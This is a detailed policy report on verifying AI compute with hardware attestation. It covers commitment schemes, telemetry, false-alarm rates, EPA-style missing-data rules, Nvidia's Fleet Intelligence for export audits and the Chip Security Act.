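*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends property-based attestation to large AI models and lists regulators among the possible verifiers. A company could use the system to show that it had fine-tuned a particular model on a particular dataset while keeping both private.

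Training datasets are often too large for the processor's protected memory, and training programs usually read them in random order. The system therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and combines the hashes in a way that gives the same result in any order. This prevents the company from swapping in other data unnoticed.

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested the system on an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100 and measured an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, which is low enough for practical use. But the regulator would need a trusted authority to say which hashes correspond to the required property, and the design does not try to defend against physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

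### Shared reviews of firmware

Firmware is easier to review once for everybody because many operators use the same releases. The Trusted Computing Group considers it impossible to audit every piece of software and suggests that vendors undergo a single vetted audit that all cloud customers can rely on.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, has run a scheme of this kind, SAFE (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), since 2023. Microsoft and Google helped set it up. Bryankel (2023) explains in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* that data-centre companies had been hiring their own reviewers, so each review reassured only the company that commissioned it.

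Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process from the point of view of an approved reviewer. The device maker supplies design documents and access to its experts, and the reviewer works out which attacks the device should resist. The review can cover up to three levels:

| Level | What the reviewer examines |
|---|---|
| Scope 1 | Flaws that could compromise a single component |
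| Scope 2 | How components interact and which of them trust each other |
| Scope 3 | Resistance to physical attacks, such as electrical pulses that make a chip skip a security check |

The maker receives a detailed private report, fixes what it can and asks for a retest. The reviewer then prepares a short public report only if the maker requests one. A new firmware release needs another review, which focuses on the changes.

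These reviews do find problems. NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities in Caliptra, the open-source root of trust that Google now uses. Caliptra's developers addressed them before the report came out.

SAFE would let a regulator match a server's measurement to firmware that an outside expert had examined, without asking the manufacturer for its source code. Bryankel argues that combining review with attestation removes the need to trust any single company. This is only partly true, because the manufacturer decides whether the review report is published.

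A listing also does not mean that the device met a fixed standard. The Open Compute Project describes listed devices as "approved", but Kondziela and colleagues stress that a SAFE review is not pass/fail. In January 2026 the project added a set of security requirements called S.O.L.I.D., which reviewers can check. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, these include protection against reverting to old firmware. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether the device is secure anyway.

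Although SAFE is already in commercial use, it protects the manufacturer's secrets but not the operator's. The regulator still has to learn which firmware each server runs, and SAFE's reviews do not cover the operator's own software.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could hide the firmware version too. Such a proof uses cryptography to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Ounsworth and colleagues suggest using these proofs to show that firmware is at least a required version, or that a component belongs to an approved set.

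To use a zero-knowledge proof, the regulator would publish a list of approved firmware hashes and send the server a nonce. The server would sign its report as usual, but the operator would keep the report instead of sending it to the regulator. The operator would then compute a proof that it had a report signed by a certified chip, with the right nonce and a firmware hash from the list. The regulator could check the proof without learning which hash it was.

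The regulator writes the list, so it applies its own reference values. If researchers found a flaw in version 6, the regulator would remove that version's hash and ask for new proofs.

This method still requires trust in the chip, although no third party has to read the evidence. An operator with a copied key could sign a false report and then construct a valid proof about it. In the more modest proposal from Ounsworth and colleagues, a trusted verifier still reads the evidence, and the proof only hides details of the verifier's findings from the relying party.

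How much computation a zero-knowledge proof takes depends on what the operator has to prove. Proving that a hash is on a list takes little. Imamura considers these proofs impractical for heavy tasks such as compiling a program or auditing its code with AI, because the work of proving grows with the complexity of the computation. Gloria Z reports that proving which model produced an output slows the model down by several orders of magnitude. A regulator might therefore use these proofs for firmware versions well before it could use them for AI training.

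### A checking program that both sides accept

Isolation hardware can give a similar result with much less overhead. The regulator would write a program that contains its reference values and checks the evidence against them. The operator would read the code to make sure it releases only the agreed answers. Both sides would then use attestation to confirm that an isolated environment had loaded exactly that program. The operator would feed in its raw evidence, and the program would give the regulator a signed result.

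Imamura describes this kind of attestation as a hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof. The program runs at close to normal speed because the hardware only has to isolate it, not prove every step of the calculation. The operator could also encrypt and store its evidence, then run it through an updated program after someone discovers a flaw.

The two sides would have to agree on the questions as well as the code, because even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot when combined. Ten well-chosen questions are enough to identify one firmware release among 1,000, since each answer halves the remaining possibilities (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

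They would also have to agree on where to put the hardware. An operator that housed it could extract its keys and forge the result, and a regulator that housed it could use the same attacks to read the evidence. Imamura recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company, but that would not help if the cloud company were under inspection. For a national regulator, an audit firm's guarded server room might be good enough, and suitable processors are already on sale.

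Rival states would find it much harder to agree. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a data centre that all parties trust, where inspectors could rerun part of the declared work, and calls this "a tall order".

### Commitments opened at random

An operator can also keep the records in its own building and later prove that it has not altered them. For each record, it gives the regulator a commitment, a short string that fixes the record's contents without revealing them.

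A bare hash would make a poor commitment because the regulator could often work out what was hashed. Suppose the operator sends H(m), where m is a record of a server's firmware. Manufacturers often publish the measurements of their firmware. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, for example, directs customers to a download page that has the reference values for a network card alongside the firmware itself. If the manufacturer has issued 200 releases, the regulator can hash the record for each one and see which matches H(m).

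The operator prevents this by adding a secret random number, r, before hashing:

C = H(r ‖ m).

If r is 256 bits long, it has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many for any computer to try. The operator needs a new r for every record. A bare hash of the weights would be safe for an unpublished AI model, since nobody could guess billions of secret numbers, but not for a model that anyone can download.

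The checks could work as follows:

1. Each server signs a report, m, in reply to the regulator's nonce. The operator computes C and sends it to the regulator.
2. Once the regulator has all the commitments, it picks some of them at random.
3. The operator opens each chosen commitment by revealing its r and m.
4. The regulator recomputes H(r ‖ m) and confirms that it equals C. It then checks the signature, nonce and measurements in the report against its own reference values.

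The operator cannot replace a bad report with a good one after it learns which records the regulator has picked. It would need a different r and m that gave the same C, and finding them is infeasible with a sound hash function. The length of r must be fixed in advance, or the operator could claim a different boundary between r and m.

As with chip inspections, opening 300 of 10,000 records would very probably reveal a bad one if 1% were bad, and the other 9,700 would stay secret. But frequent checks would reduce this secrecy. If the regulator opened a random 3% every day, after 30 days it would have seen records from about 60% of the servers at least once (1 − 0.97³⁰). Monthly checks would reveal much less but would take longer to find a violation.

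Commitments also let the regulator recheck old reports. After learning of the flaw in version 6, it could open a new sample of January's records and check them against its new reference values. It could compare only the servers in the sample, because the random numbers make identical records look different.

A commitment made in January proves that the operator has not changed the record since, but not that the record was true. The regulator still depends on the chip's signature and a complete list of chips to check that it was true. The method needs only an ordinary hash function and somewhere to store the records, so operators could start using it now. Gloria Z describes a similar way AI companies could declare their work, using hashes that commit a company to the model, data and output without revealing them.

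### Telemetry is harder to share

Telemetry is data about a running machine, such as its power use or the number of operations it has performed. It could reveal a forbidden job that boot measurements would miss, but the same details also reveal secrets about lawful jobs.

A processor's performance counters can reveal secrets. If an encryption program performs an extra multiplication for each 1 in its secret key but none for a 0, anyone who can read the counter after each step can work out the key. The CounterSEVeillance attacks on isolated virtual machines, which Gloria Z mentions, exploit this kind of difference. Even without the counters, an observer may be able to identify users by matching the times of their requests to the traffic on a machine.

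Hourly totals would be much safer to share. If they were accurate, they could show that a chip had performed more operations than its owner had declared, and nobody could use them to reconstruct a key. But they would reveal little about what kind of work the chip was doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is difficult to classify a chip's work from power use and similar measures if the operator is trying to deceive the verifier. It says temporary access to the operator's code would help, but many operators would want to keep that code secret.

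The counters may also be wrong. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs. An operator could therefore hand over sensitive data and still mislead the regulator.

Monfared and colleagues instead studied what an outsider could learn by giving a GPU tasks and timing its answers. One task is to multiply large random matrices, which uses the same circuits as AI training. If the GPU is busy with another job, the answer takes longer. The regulator learns how busy the GPU is but never sees the other job's data. The tasks take up computing power the operator could otherwise use. Monfared and colleagues present the results as indicators of use, not as proof.

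If an indicator looked suspicious, the regulator would need more detail. The operator could commit to its full telemetry every hour, and the regulator could pick the suspicious hours for a jointly approved program to examine. The program would report only whether the activity matched the declared job. But the regulator would still need counters that the operator could not falsify, and both sides would have to accept the hardware the program ran on.

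## Failed and missing reports without the operator's records

A regulator that sees the raw measurements can tell that a server reported the wrong hash, but not why. An operator checking its own servers looks up the reason in its records, while the regulator has to ask the operator, which is the party under suspicion.

### What an operator looks up after a failed check

Operators record repairs, software rollouts and power cuts for their own purposes, and these records explain many failures:

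| What the check finds | A record that could explain it |
|---|---|
| One server has an unfamiliar network card | A repair ticket for a card that a technician replaced that morning |
| 400 servers report the same unexpected kernel | The rollout schedule, if those servers were due for an update |
| One server reports firmware from three years ago | Stock records for a spare part that sat in storage |
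| 40 servers in one row stop replying together | An outage log that shows a failed power unit |

*PRA-TLS* (2026) cites a case study of Keylime, an open-source attestation tool, in which unexpected operating-system updates made uncompromised machines fail attestation. Someone with the update log could dismiss such alarms in minutes.

Diagnosing harder cases requires records from several companies. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers with 504 Nvidia GPUs, on which the company Upstage trained a large language model. Training once took more than eight hours to start instead of a few minutes, and engineers couldn't explain the delay from either the application's logs or the storage system's data. They found the cause only after they put data from the application, scheduler, network and storage on one timeline.

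Five companies shared this monitoring system, which collected about 751 kinds of measurement, but they still could not explain four of the 21 server failures that Lablup examined. In another case, a server stopped detecting one of its GPUs without any error code being reported, and the engineers replaced the GPU. In attestation reports alone, this would look the same as a diversion, because in both cases one chip stops replying and a different one takes its place.

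### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a verifier checks 100,000 machines every day. Someone has tampered with ten of them, and the checks catch nine. Another 0.1% of the machines, or about 100, fail for innocent reasons. An operator could use its records to clear 95 of those 100, which would leave about 14 failures to investigate instead of 109.

| | Without the records | With the records |
|---|---|---|
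| Tampered machines that fail | 9 | 9 |
| Innocent failures still unexplained | 100 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9 ÷ 109 ≈ 8% | 9 ÷ 14 ≈ 64% |

The regulator could ask for the records, but it would reach 64% only if the records were accurate. An operator that had itself tampered with the machines could write false repair tickets to explain the nine alarms its tampering caused, leaving the regulator with only the five false alarms.

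Some repairs leave records outside the company. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a training platform with about 2,000 AI processors, reports that repair times depend mainly on outside firms' servicing schedules. A regulator could compare the operator's repair tickets with those firms' records. A bug in a software rollout leaves no outside record, and Google says such bugs cause most of its failures.

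The assumed failure rate of 0.1% is realistic for a well-run cluster but low for a new one. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) from vivo AI Lab says the phone maker's engineers cut the daily rate of hardware failures in a cluster of thousands of GPUs from 2% to 0.1%. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's rate of 2–5% a month, or roughly 0.07–0.17% a day. Lablup recorded 17 failures among 63 servers in 55 days, or about 0.5% a day.

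| Daily rate of innocent alarms | Cluster with a similar hardware failure rate | Innocent alarms per 100,000 machines | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | vivo AI Lab, after improvements | 100 | 8% |
| 0.5% | Lablup | 500 | 2% |
| 2% | vivo AI Lab, at first | 2,000 | 0.4% |

These rates are only a rough guide, because attestation can also fail after a software mistake, and many broken machines would send no report. Records may also explain fewer than the assumed 95% of innocent failures. If they left 19% unexplained, as in Lablup's cluster, the share of alarms that are real would be 32% instead of 64%.

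### Hiding within the ordinary failure rate

Nine extra failures would not stand out on any one day. If innocent failures occurred independently and averaged 100 a day, the count would fall between about 80 and 120 on 95% of days.

Over a month the excess would be easier to see. The regulator would expect 3,000 failures, give or take about 110, and would count 3,270. But to make that comparison, the regulator has to know the true rate of innocent failures, which it can learn only from the operator's past reports. If the operator had tampered with machines from the start, the regulator would take 109 failures a day as normal.

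Real failures also come in groups. A faulty rollout might make a thousand machines fail in one afternoon, and ten more failures caused by tampering would be hard to notice among them. An operator could also tamper with machines that have a long history of faults. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times staff kept a server out of a training job.

Raising the alarm sooner would not solve this. A hash either matches or it doesn't, but the regulator has to decide how many late or failed replies to tolerate before raising an alarm. Suppose a stricter rule caught all ten tampered machines but tripled the false alarms to 300. Only 3% of alarms would then be real, and the regulator would have to investigate 200 more false alarms to catch one more tampered machine. A more lenient rule, such as waiting for three failures on successive days, would remove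 many false alarms but let an operator misuse a machine for two days at a time.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verification between rival states, calls this the attribution problem. A wrong hash might come from cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a mistake in the checking software. The checks deter a state less if it can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if its rival treats every bug as a violation.

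The draft recommends testing the system in advance to learn which false alarms are typical. It also recommends that the two sides agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that must end in a finding of either error or cheating. The draft does not specify what an investigation would involve, which is partly a political question.

### Machines that do not report

A missing report gives the regulator even less to work with, since there is no wrong hash to examine. All the machines in this table are on the regulator's list, but they would look the same from outside:

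| State of the machine | Where the operator would look | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | Work schedule | Power meter |
| Air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks | Network plan | The machine itself, on a visit |
| In storage | Stock list | The warehouse |
| Broken | Repair ticket | The repair firm's records |
| Diverted to another user or country | Shipping papers, if any exist | Whether the operator can produce the machine |

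Many machines can be out of service for long periods for innocent reasons. If 100 of the 100,000 machines broke each day and repairs took two weeks on average, 1,400 would be out of service at any time. Another 100 machines that stopped reporting would hardly change the total. But if each held eight GPUs of the kind in the earlier 10,000-GPU example, those 100 machines could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about two weeks at full speed.

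The regulator has to treat a missing report at least as seriously as a failed one. If it sent an inspector after a failed report but only a reminder after a missing one, an operator would disconnect any machine it had tampered with. Google doesn't have this problem with its own servers, because it gives no work to a server that doesn't reply.

### Withholding credentials and enforcing a law

An operator can act on a failed check before it knows the cause. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested this by running an unapproved script on a server that Keylime was monitoring. Keylime detected the script in under a second, and the other servers had cut off their connections to the machine within about three seconds. If the alarm had been false, the user would have lost some computing time.

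Whether to act on an alarm depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm from ignoring a real alarm, and c the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c / (c + H).

For an operator, c might be $500 for a day without one server, and H might be $1 million for a breach. The operator should then withhold credentials if p is above 0.05%, so an alarm with an 8% chance of being real is more than enough reason to do so.

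A regulator needs much better evidence to accuse a company. If a false accusation did as much harm as a missed violation, p would have to exceed 50%. If it did four times as much harm, p would have to exceed 80%, and even the operator's 64% would be too low. The regulator must also give the company a chance to answer and then convince a court or, under a treaty, other governments.

Meanwhile the machine usually keeps running, because the regulator has no credentials to withhold. A case that took six months would outlast the forbidden 116-day training run in the earlier example.

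The evidence may also be gone before an inspector arrives. Google's repair system automatically reimages a server that fails, so an inspector who arrived the next day would find a clean machine. An operator with something to hide could reimage a server too and call it routine maintenance.

### Declared maintenance and limits on absence

The regulator could require operators to declare maintenance in advance. An operator might report on Monday that it will replace the network cards in rack 12 on Wednesday, and list the new cards' identities. The operator could not invent the repair after learning which machines had failed. If advance notices accounted for 70 of the 100 innocent alarms in the example, the share of real alarms would rise from 8% to 23%.

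An operator can't give advance notice of a breakdown, and it shouldn't have to delay an urgent security fix to give notice. In both cases, it could instead commit to its repair log every hour, using the random-number method that also works for measurements. It would then have to write any false ticket before it knew which failures the regulator would ask about. It could still declare maintenance that never took place, so inspectors would need to visit some of the racks.

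Regulators could deal with missing reports by limiting how long they can go unexplained. For instance, the operator might have to show an inspector any machine that had not reported for more than two days. This would work against smuggling, because a chip in another country could not be brought back every two days.

It would work less well against hidden computing in the same building. An operator could take 100 machines out of contact for two days, then return them and take out another 100. With 100,000 machines, it could do this for more than five years without using the same machine twice. Moving the work would take little time, because training programs regularly save their progress in files called checkpoints. In Lablup's cluster, loading a checkpoint took a median of 31 minutes, about 1% of two days.

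The regulator would therefore also need to limit how many machines can be absent at once. An honest operator with a new cluster could easily exceed that limit. vivo AI Lab's failure rate was 20 times higher at first than after its engineers had dealt with recurring faults, so a limit based on mature clusters would penalise companies for installing new hardware.

### Counting missing data against the operator

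A US rule already makes missing data expensive for power plants. Most plants that burn fossil fuels must measure their emissions continuously and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under cap-and-trade programmes, a plant needs enough permits to cover the emissions it reports. When a monitor fails, the plant must fill the gap with an estimate, which becomes less favourable to the plant as gaps grow longer or more frequent.

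The steps depend on the monitor's availability, which EPA (2021) defines as the share of the last 8,760 operating hours with valid data. The federal regulations, in eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, set these values for sulphur dioxide:

| Availability | Length of the gap | Value the plant must report |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
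| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | The maximum potential concentration |

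EPA does not have to prove that a plant switched off its monitor on purpose. The plant pays for the missing data whatever the cause, so it has a reason to keep the monitor working.

Plants have kept their monitors running. *Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data* reports that they substituted data less than 3% of the time in the second quarter of 1996, soon after the system began. EPA (2021) reports a figure of 0.6% for 2015 to 2019. Better equipment may explain part of the improvement, but the low figure shows that plants can comply with a strict rule.

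For AI chips, the equivalent would be to assume that a chip that stopped reporting was running undeclared work at full speed. This would be much harsher than the rule for power plants, because a plant with missing reports buys more permits, while an AI operator under a fixed limit would appear to have broken the law. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, 1,000 GPUs that spent 30 days in a warehouse would count as 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

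The emissions rule also applies only while a plant burns fuel, according to eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*. A regulator of AI chips would first have to find out whether a chip that stopped reporting was still running. The regulator could follow another part of the emissions rule, which allows lower estimates if a plant proves that its pollution controls were working while data was missing. An operator could likewise avoid the full-speed assumption by showing that its chips were idle, using evidence such as an inspector's seal on the crates or readings from a power meter that the operator doesn't control.

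The allowance for short gaps might also have to be smaller for AI clusters than for power plants, which get the mildest treatment as long as their monitors work 95% of the time. In the example data centre with 10,000 GPUs, a 5% gap would be enough to reach the draft treaty's limit in 23 days.

A strict rule also needs exceptions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, travel restrictions kept contractors from testing monitors on time, and plants would have had to discard accurate readings and report inflated estimates instead. EPA's *Frequent Questions About Quality-Assurance Requirements During the COVID-19 National Emergency* explains the temporary exception that the agency made in April 2020. Plants could keep using their readings if they notified EPA within five business days of a missed test, gave a detailed reason and certified that they qualified. EPA published a list of the plants that had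 delayed tests, and the exception would expire after 180 days at the latest. A regulator of AI chips could make similar exceptions for floods or urgent firmware fixes.

Penalties for missing data do not ensure that the reported data is accurate. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Effectively Screens Air Emissions Data from Continuous Monitoring Systems* (2019) concluded that the agency could do more to verify how well the monitors performed.

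### Inspectors on site and inspections after an alarm

Resident inspectors, who work at the data centre permanently, could examine a failed server within hours. They could also compare repair tickets with what technicians did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a treaty's inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.

Staffing data centres with inspectors would be expensive. Keeping one inspector on duty at all hours takes about five people, so 100 data centres would need 500, nearly twice as many inspectors as the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Operators would also worry about spying, particularly if the inspectors came from a rival state. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* suggests using teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another.

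Visits after an alarm would need fewer people. An 8% chance that an alarm is real is too low for an accusation but high enough to justify a visit, since a machine picked at random from the 100,000 would have only a 0.01% chance of being one of the ten tampered with.

If inspectors examined ten of the 109 failed machines each day, they would have about a 59% chance of including at least one tampered machine. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector a year, four inspectors could handle the resulting 3,650 inspections a year if a machine took no longer to examine than a chip. A full examination of a server would probably take longer.

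The regulator should choose machines to inspect as soon as they fail a check, before the operator can reimage them, and include some that sent no report. The operator would then have to leave the chosen machines untouched until the inspectors arrived. If that took three days, about 30 machines would be idle at any time, a small loss for a fleet of 100,000. The regulator would also need to inspect some machines that had passed, because one of the ten tampered machines in the example never sets off an alarm.

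## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence as evidence for US export audits

Nvidia is starting to use attestation to help enforce export controls. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it will require neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out its GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service. Nvidia says the service lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. In such an audit the operator is a possible suspect, but Nvidia designed the service for operators that wanted to monitor themselves.

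### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as a way for data-centre managers to save power, catch overheating and spot failing parts. Customers could choose whether to install it and would manage their own data. Nvidia also said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. It released the finished service for free in May 2026.

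At first, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg described the November announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

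In the same announcement, Nvidia created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board. A new vice-president will lead a team that tracks supply chains and works with governments on possible diversions. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that its products were still there.

Nvidia was under heavy political pressure at the time. When its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, senators from both parties asked him about smuggling and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose chips Nvidia had struggled to locate (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

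In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported at the time. He later acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

### How a GPU reports to Nvidia

Nvidia's technical documents describe the following steps:

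1. The customer creates an enrolment token, a code that lets a server join the service, and chooses how long it stays valid.
2. The customer installs a program called the agent on each server and enrols it with the token. The server appears in the customer's inventory within about five minutes.
3. The agent asks each GPU for its measurements, and the GPU signs them.
4. The agent sends this evidence to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares it with reference values that Nvidia produces when it builds the firmware.
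5. The attestation service returns a pass or fail, which the customer can see on a dashboard.

The check runs daily or whenever the customer requests it. The agent also continuously sends telemetry, including usage, temperature, power and errors. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell chips and their successors, Vera Rubin. It only monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Gu and colleagues extracted signed reports from an H100, so the limitation lies in the service rather than the hardware. For now, a neocloud with only Hopper chips could meet Nvidia's requirement without giving BIS any signed evidence from this service.

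### What the chip signs and what the customer enters

An auditor who opened a Fleet Intelligence report would find signed facts next to information that the operator could have made up:

| Information | Where it comes from | What a dishonest operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| GPU identity and firmware measurements | The GPU signs them | Forge them only with a copied key |
| Pass or fail | Nvidia's attestation service | Edit a downloaded copy, but not Nvidia's own record |
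| Driver and operating-system versions | The agent reads them from the server | Alter the agent so that it sends false versions |
| Usage, power, temperature and errors | The agent reads them from the server | Invent readings |
| Site, machine group and tags | The customer enters them | Enter a false site |
| List of enrolled machines | The customer decides which to enrol | Leave machines out |

The sites matter most for export control. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* calls them Compute Zones, each of which groups machines in a similar location, such as a data centre, state or country. A newly enrolled server appears as "Unassigned" until the customer puts it in a zone.

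Suppose a company enrols 1,000 GPUs and assigns them all to a zone called Kuala Lumpur. It then ships 200 of them to another country and reconnects them there. They are still genuine Nvidia chips with approved firmware, so they pass the daily check, and the dashboard still lists them under Kuala Lumpur.

Customers can download the inventory as a CSV file, which anyone can edit. They can also change how long Nvidia keeps their data, which is 365 days by default. BIS would therefore need to get the records directly from Nvidia and have Nvidia set a minimum retention period.

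### How the service establishes location

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence can verify where a chip is, but it does not appear to have published its method. The December 2025 announcement, the May 2026 technical post and the user guide describe no location check apart from the zones that customers assign. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says Huang Faced About 15 Hours of Congressional Questioning* (2026), Nvidia repeated after Huang's testimony that the service could help establish the identity and location of its chips, again without explaining how.

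Nvidia could add a delay-based check, in which servers at known locations time a GPU's signed replies to calculate the farthest it could be from them. According to Transformer, Nvidia says its GPUs can already gather the necessary data, and developers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips. But Nvidia has not said whether Fleet Intelligence uses signal delay, where any timing servers are, or whether BIS audits would include the results.

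An auditor needs these details because some methods are much stronger than others. Anyone can type in a false zone. The internet address an agent connects from is slightly better evidence, but an operator could route the connection through a computer in the approved building. Signal delay is much harder to fake without a copy of the GPU's key.

Until Nvidia publishes a method, BIS can treat a pass as good evidence that a particular Blackwell or Vera Rubin chip exists and is running approved firmware, but not as evidence of where the chip is.

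### How well the service suits a suspect operator

Fleet Intelligence fixes one of the main weaknesses of a cloud company's checks on its own servers. Nvidia writes the reference values and runs the verifier, so a neocloud cannot get a false pass by approving its own software or altering the verifier.

However, Nvidia is not neutral. It earns money from the companies it would be checking, and senators are investigating its own sales. Nvidia does have a reason to be strict, because it could lose export licences over a serious smuggling case, but BIS would have to trust that this risk mattered more to Nvidia than keeping a large customer.

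The operator still has physical control of the GPUs, and the main danger for an export audit is that the operator will move them. A GPU has to be off during a long journey, so it would miss several daily checks. BIS could use these gaps as leads if it were told about them and operators had to explain them.

Fleet Intelligence's coverage is still small. Nvidia says that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that the number is growing, but Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Some of the monitored GPUs may be Hopper chips, which the service cannot attest, and some may be in the United States, where Lambda, one of the early users, is based.

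The new requirement will add neoclouds outside the United States, but not US cloud companies or foreign firms that use their own chips, so it would probably miss the Californian customers with Chinese owners that CBS News reported on. A neocloud that complies could also leave some GPUs unenrolled. Nvidia could look for these by comparing enrolments with its sales records, although those records may not name the final buyer.

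The service needs less disclosure than many forms of verification. Nvidia sees the raw measurements, and BIS could work from Nvidia's verdicts, because an export audit depends more on a chip's identity than on its exact firmware version. Customers may worry more about disclosure to Nvidia, because the telemetry shows how busy their GPUs are, which is useful to Nvidia in selling them more.

The telemetry also gives an auditor some context that a bare verdict lacks. If a GPU stops reporting after a week of memory errors, it has probably broken down. If a healthy one stops reporting along with 200 others, an inspector should visit. But the agent collects these readings on the operator's server, so an operator that planned to divert a GPU could fake a week of memory errors first.

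### What the service adds to site visits

Fleet Intelligence would be most useful alongside the site visits that Nvidia has promised to continue. A visitor could ask the operator to run a check on the spot, then compare the results with the number of GPUs in the racks. Non-working replicas, like those alleged in the Super Micro case, would be missing from the results because they cannot produce a signed report.

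The check alone would not prove that the GPUs in the room had produced the reports, since the reports might come from GPUs elsewhere. To test this, the visitor could pick a server and have the operator switch it off. If reports from its supposed GPUs kept arriving, those GPUs would have to be somewhere else.

Visits alone did not establish where all of Megaspeed's chips had gone. Daily signed reports would have shown investigators which chips were still running and when each had last responded.

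### CSET's comparison of location checks

In *Tracking AI Chips*, published by the Georgetown research centre CSET in September 2026, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compare ways to check a chip's location. They judge each method on its verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and conclude that the best approach combines delay-based checks, which they call ping-based location verification, with physical inspections to follow up leads.

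CSET rates video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory tools as less robust than pings. Avellar notes that an operator could stage a video or generate it with AI. Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia has documented it, is closest to an inventory tool. If Nvidia added a delay-based check and published how it worked, the service would move into CSET's preferred category.

CSET also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. If each buyer had to report only on its own chips, regulators would have to rely on smugglers' shell companies to report missing chips.

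To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers that time the chips and collect the results. An operator that ran the servers could falsify the times. Nvidia would have less reason to falsify them, but it might be slow to report a large customer. A certified third party could lose its certification if it hid a failed check, although BIS would still have to audit it.

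CSET expects the cost to be manageable but not trivial, and finds that pings scale better to large numbers of chips than physical inspections do. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new timing servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is 0.5% of the $2.5 billion at stake in the Super Micro case. Renting existing cloud servers, as the H100 demonstration did, might cost less, but BIS would also have to pay people to investigate the leads.

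CSET expects location checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It therefore recommends that regulators let companies choose their own methods at first, and that BIS decide after a trial period whether to require particular ones. Nvidia's requirement could be part of such a trial, but only if BIS or outside researchers can see how often the service misses a chip that has moved.

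### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. By July, the Senate's planned amendment to the annual defence bill included it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office.

On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal says that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that they expected to release the defence bill within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act is likely to become law, but it had not as of 4 December.

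The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism for detecting diversion from options in the March text that include software, hardware and periodic inspections of the buyer's site. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator might know when to expect them and could prepare. She also shows how the deadlines have lengthened since the Act's introduction:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
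|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year |
| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Commerce must finish assessing stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |

After that assessment, Commerce could take another two years to require the stronger mechanisms, or decide not to require them at all.

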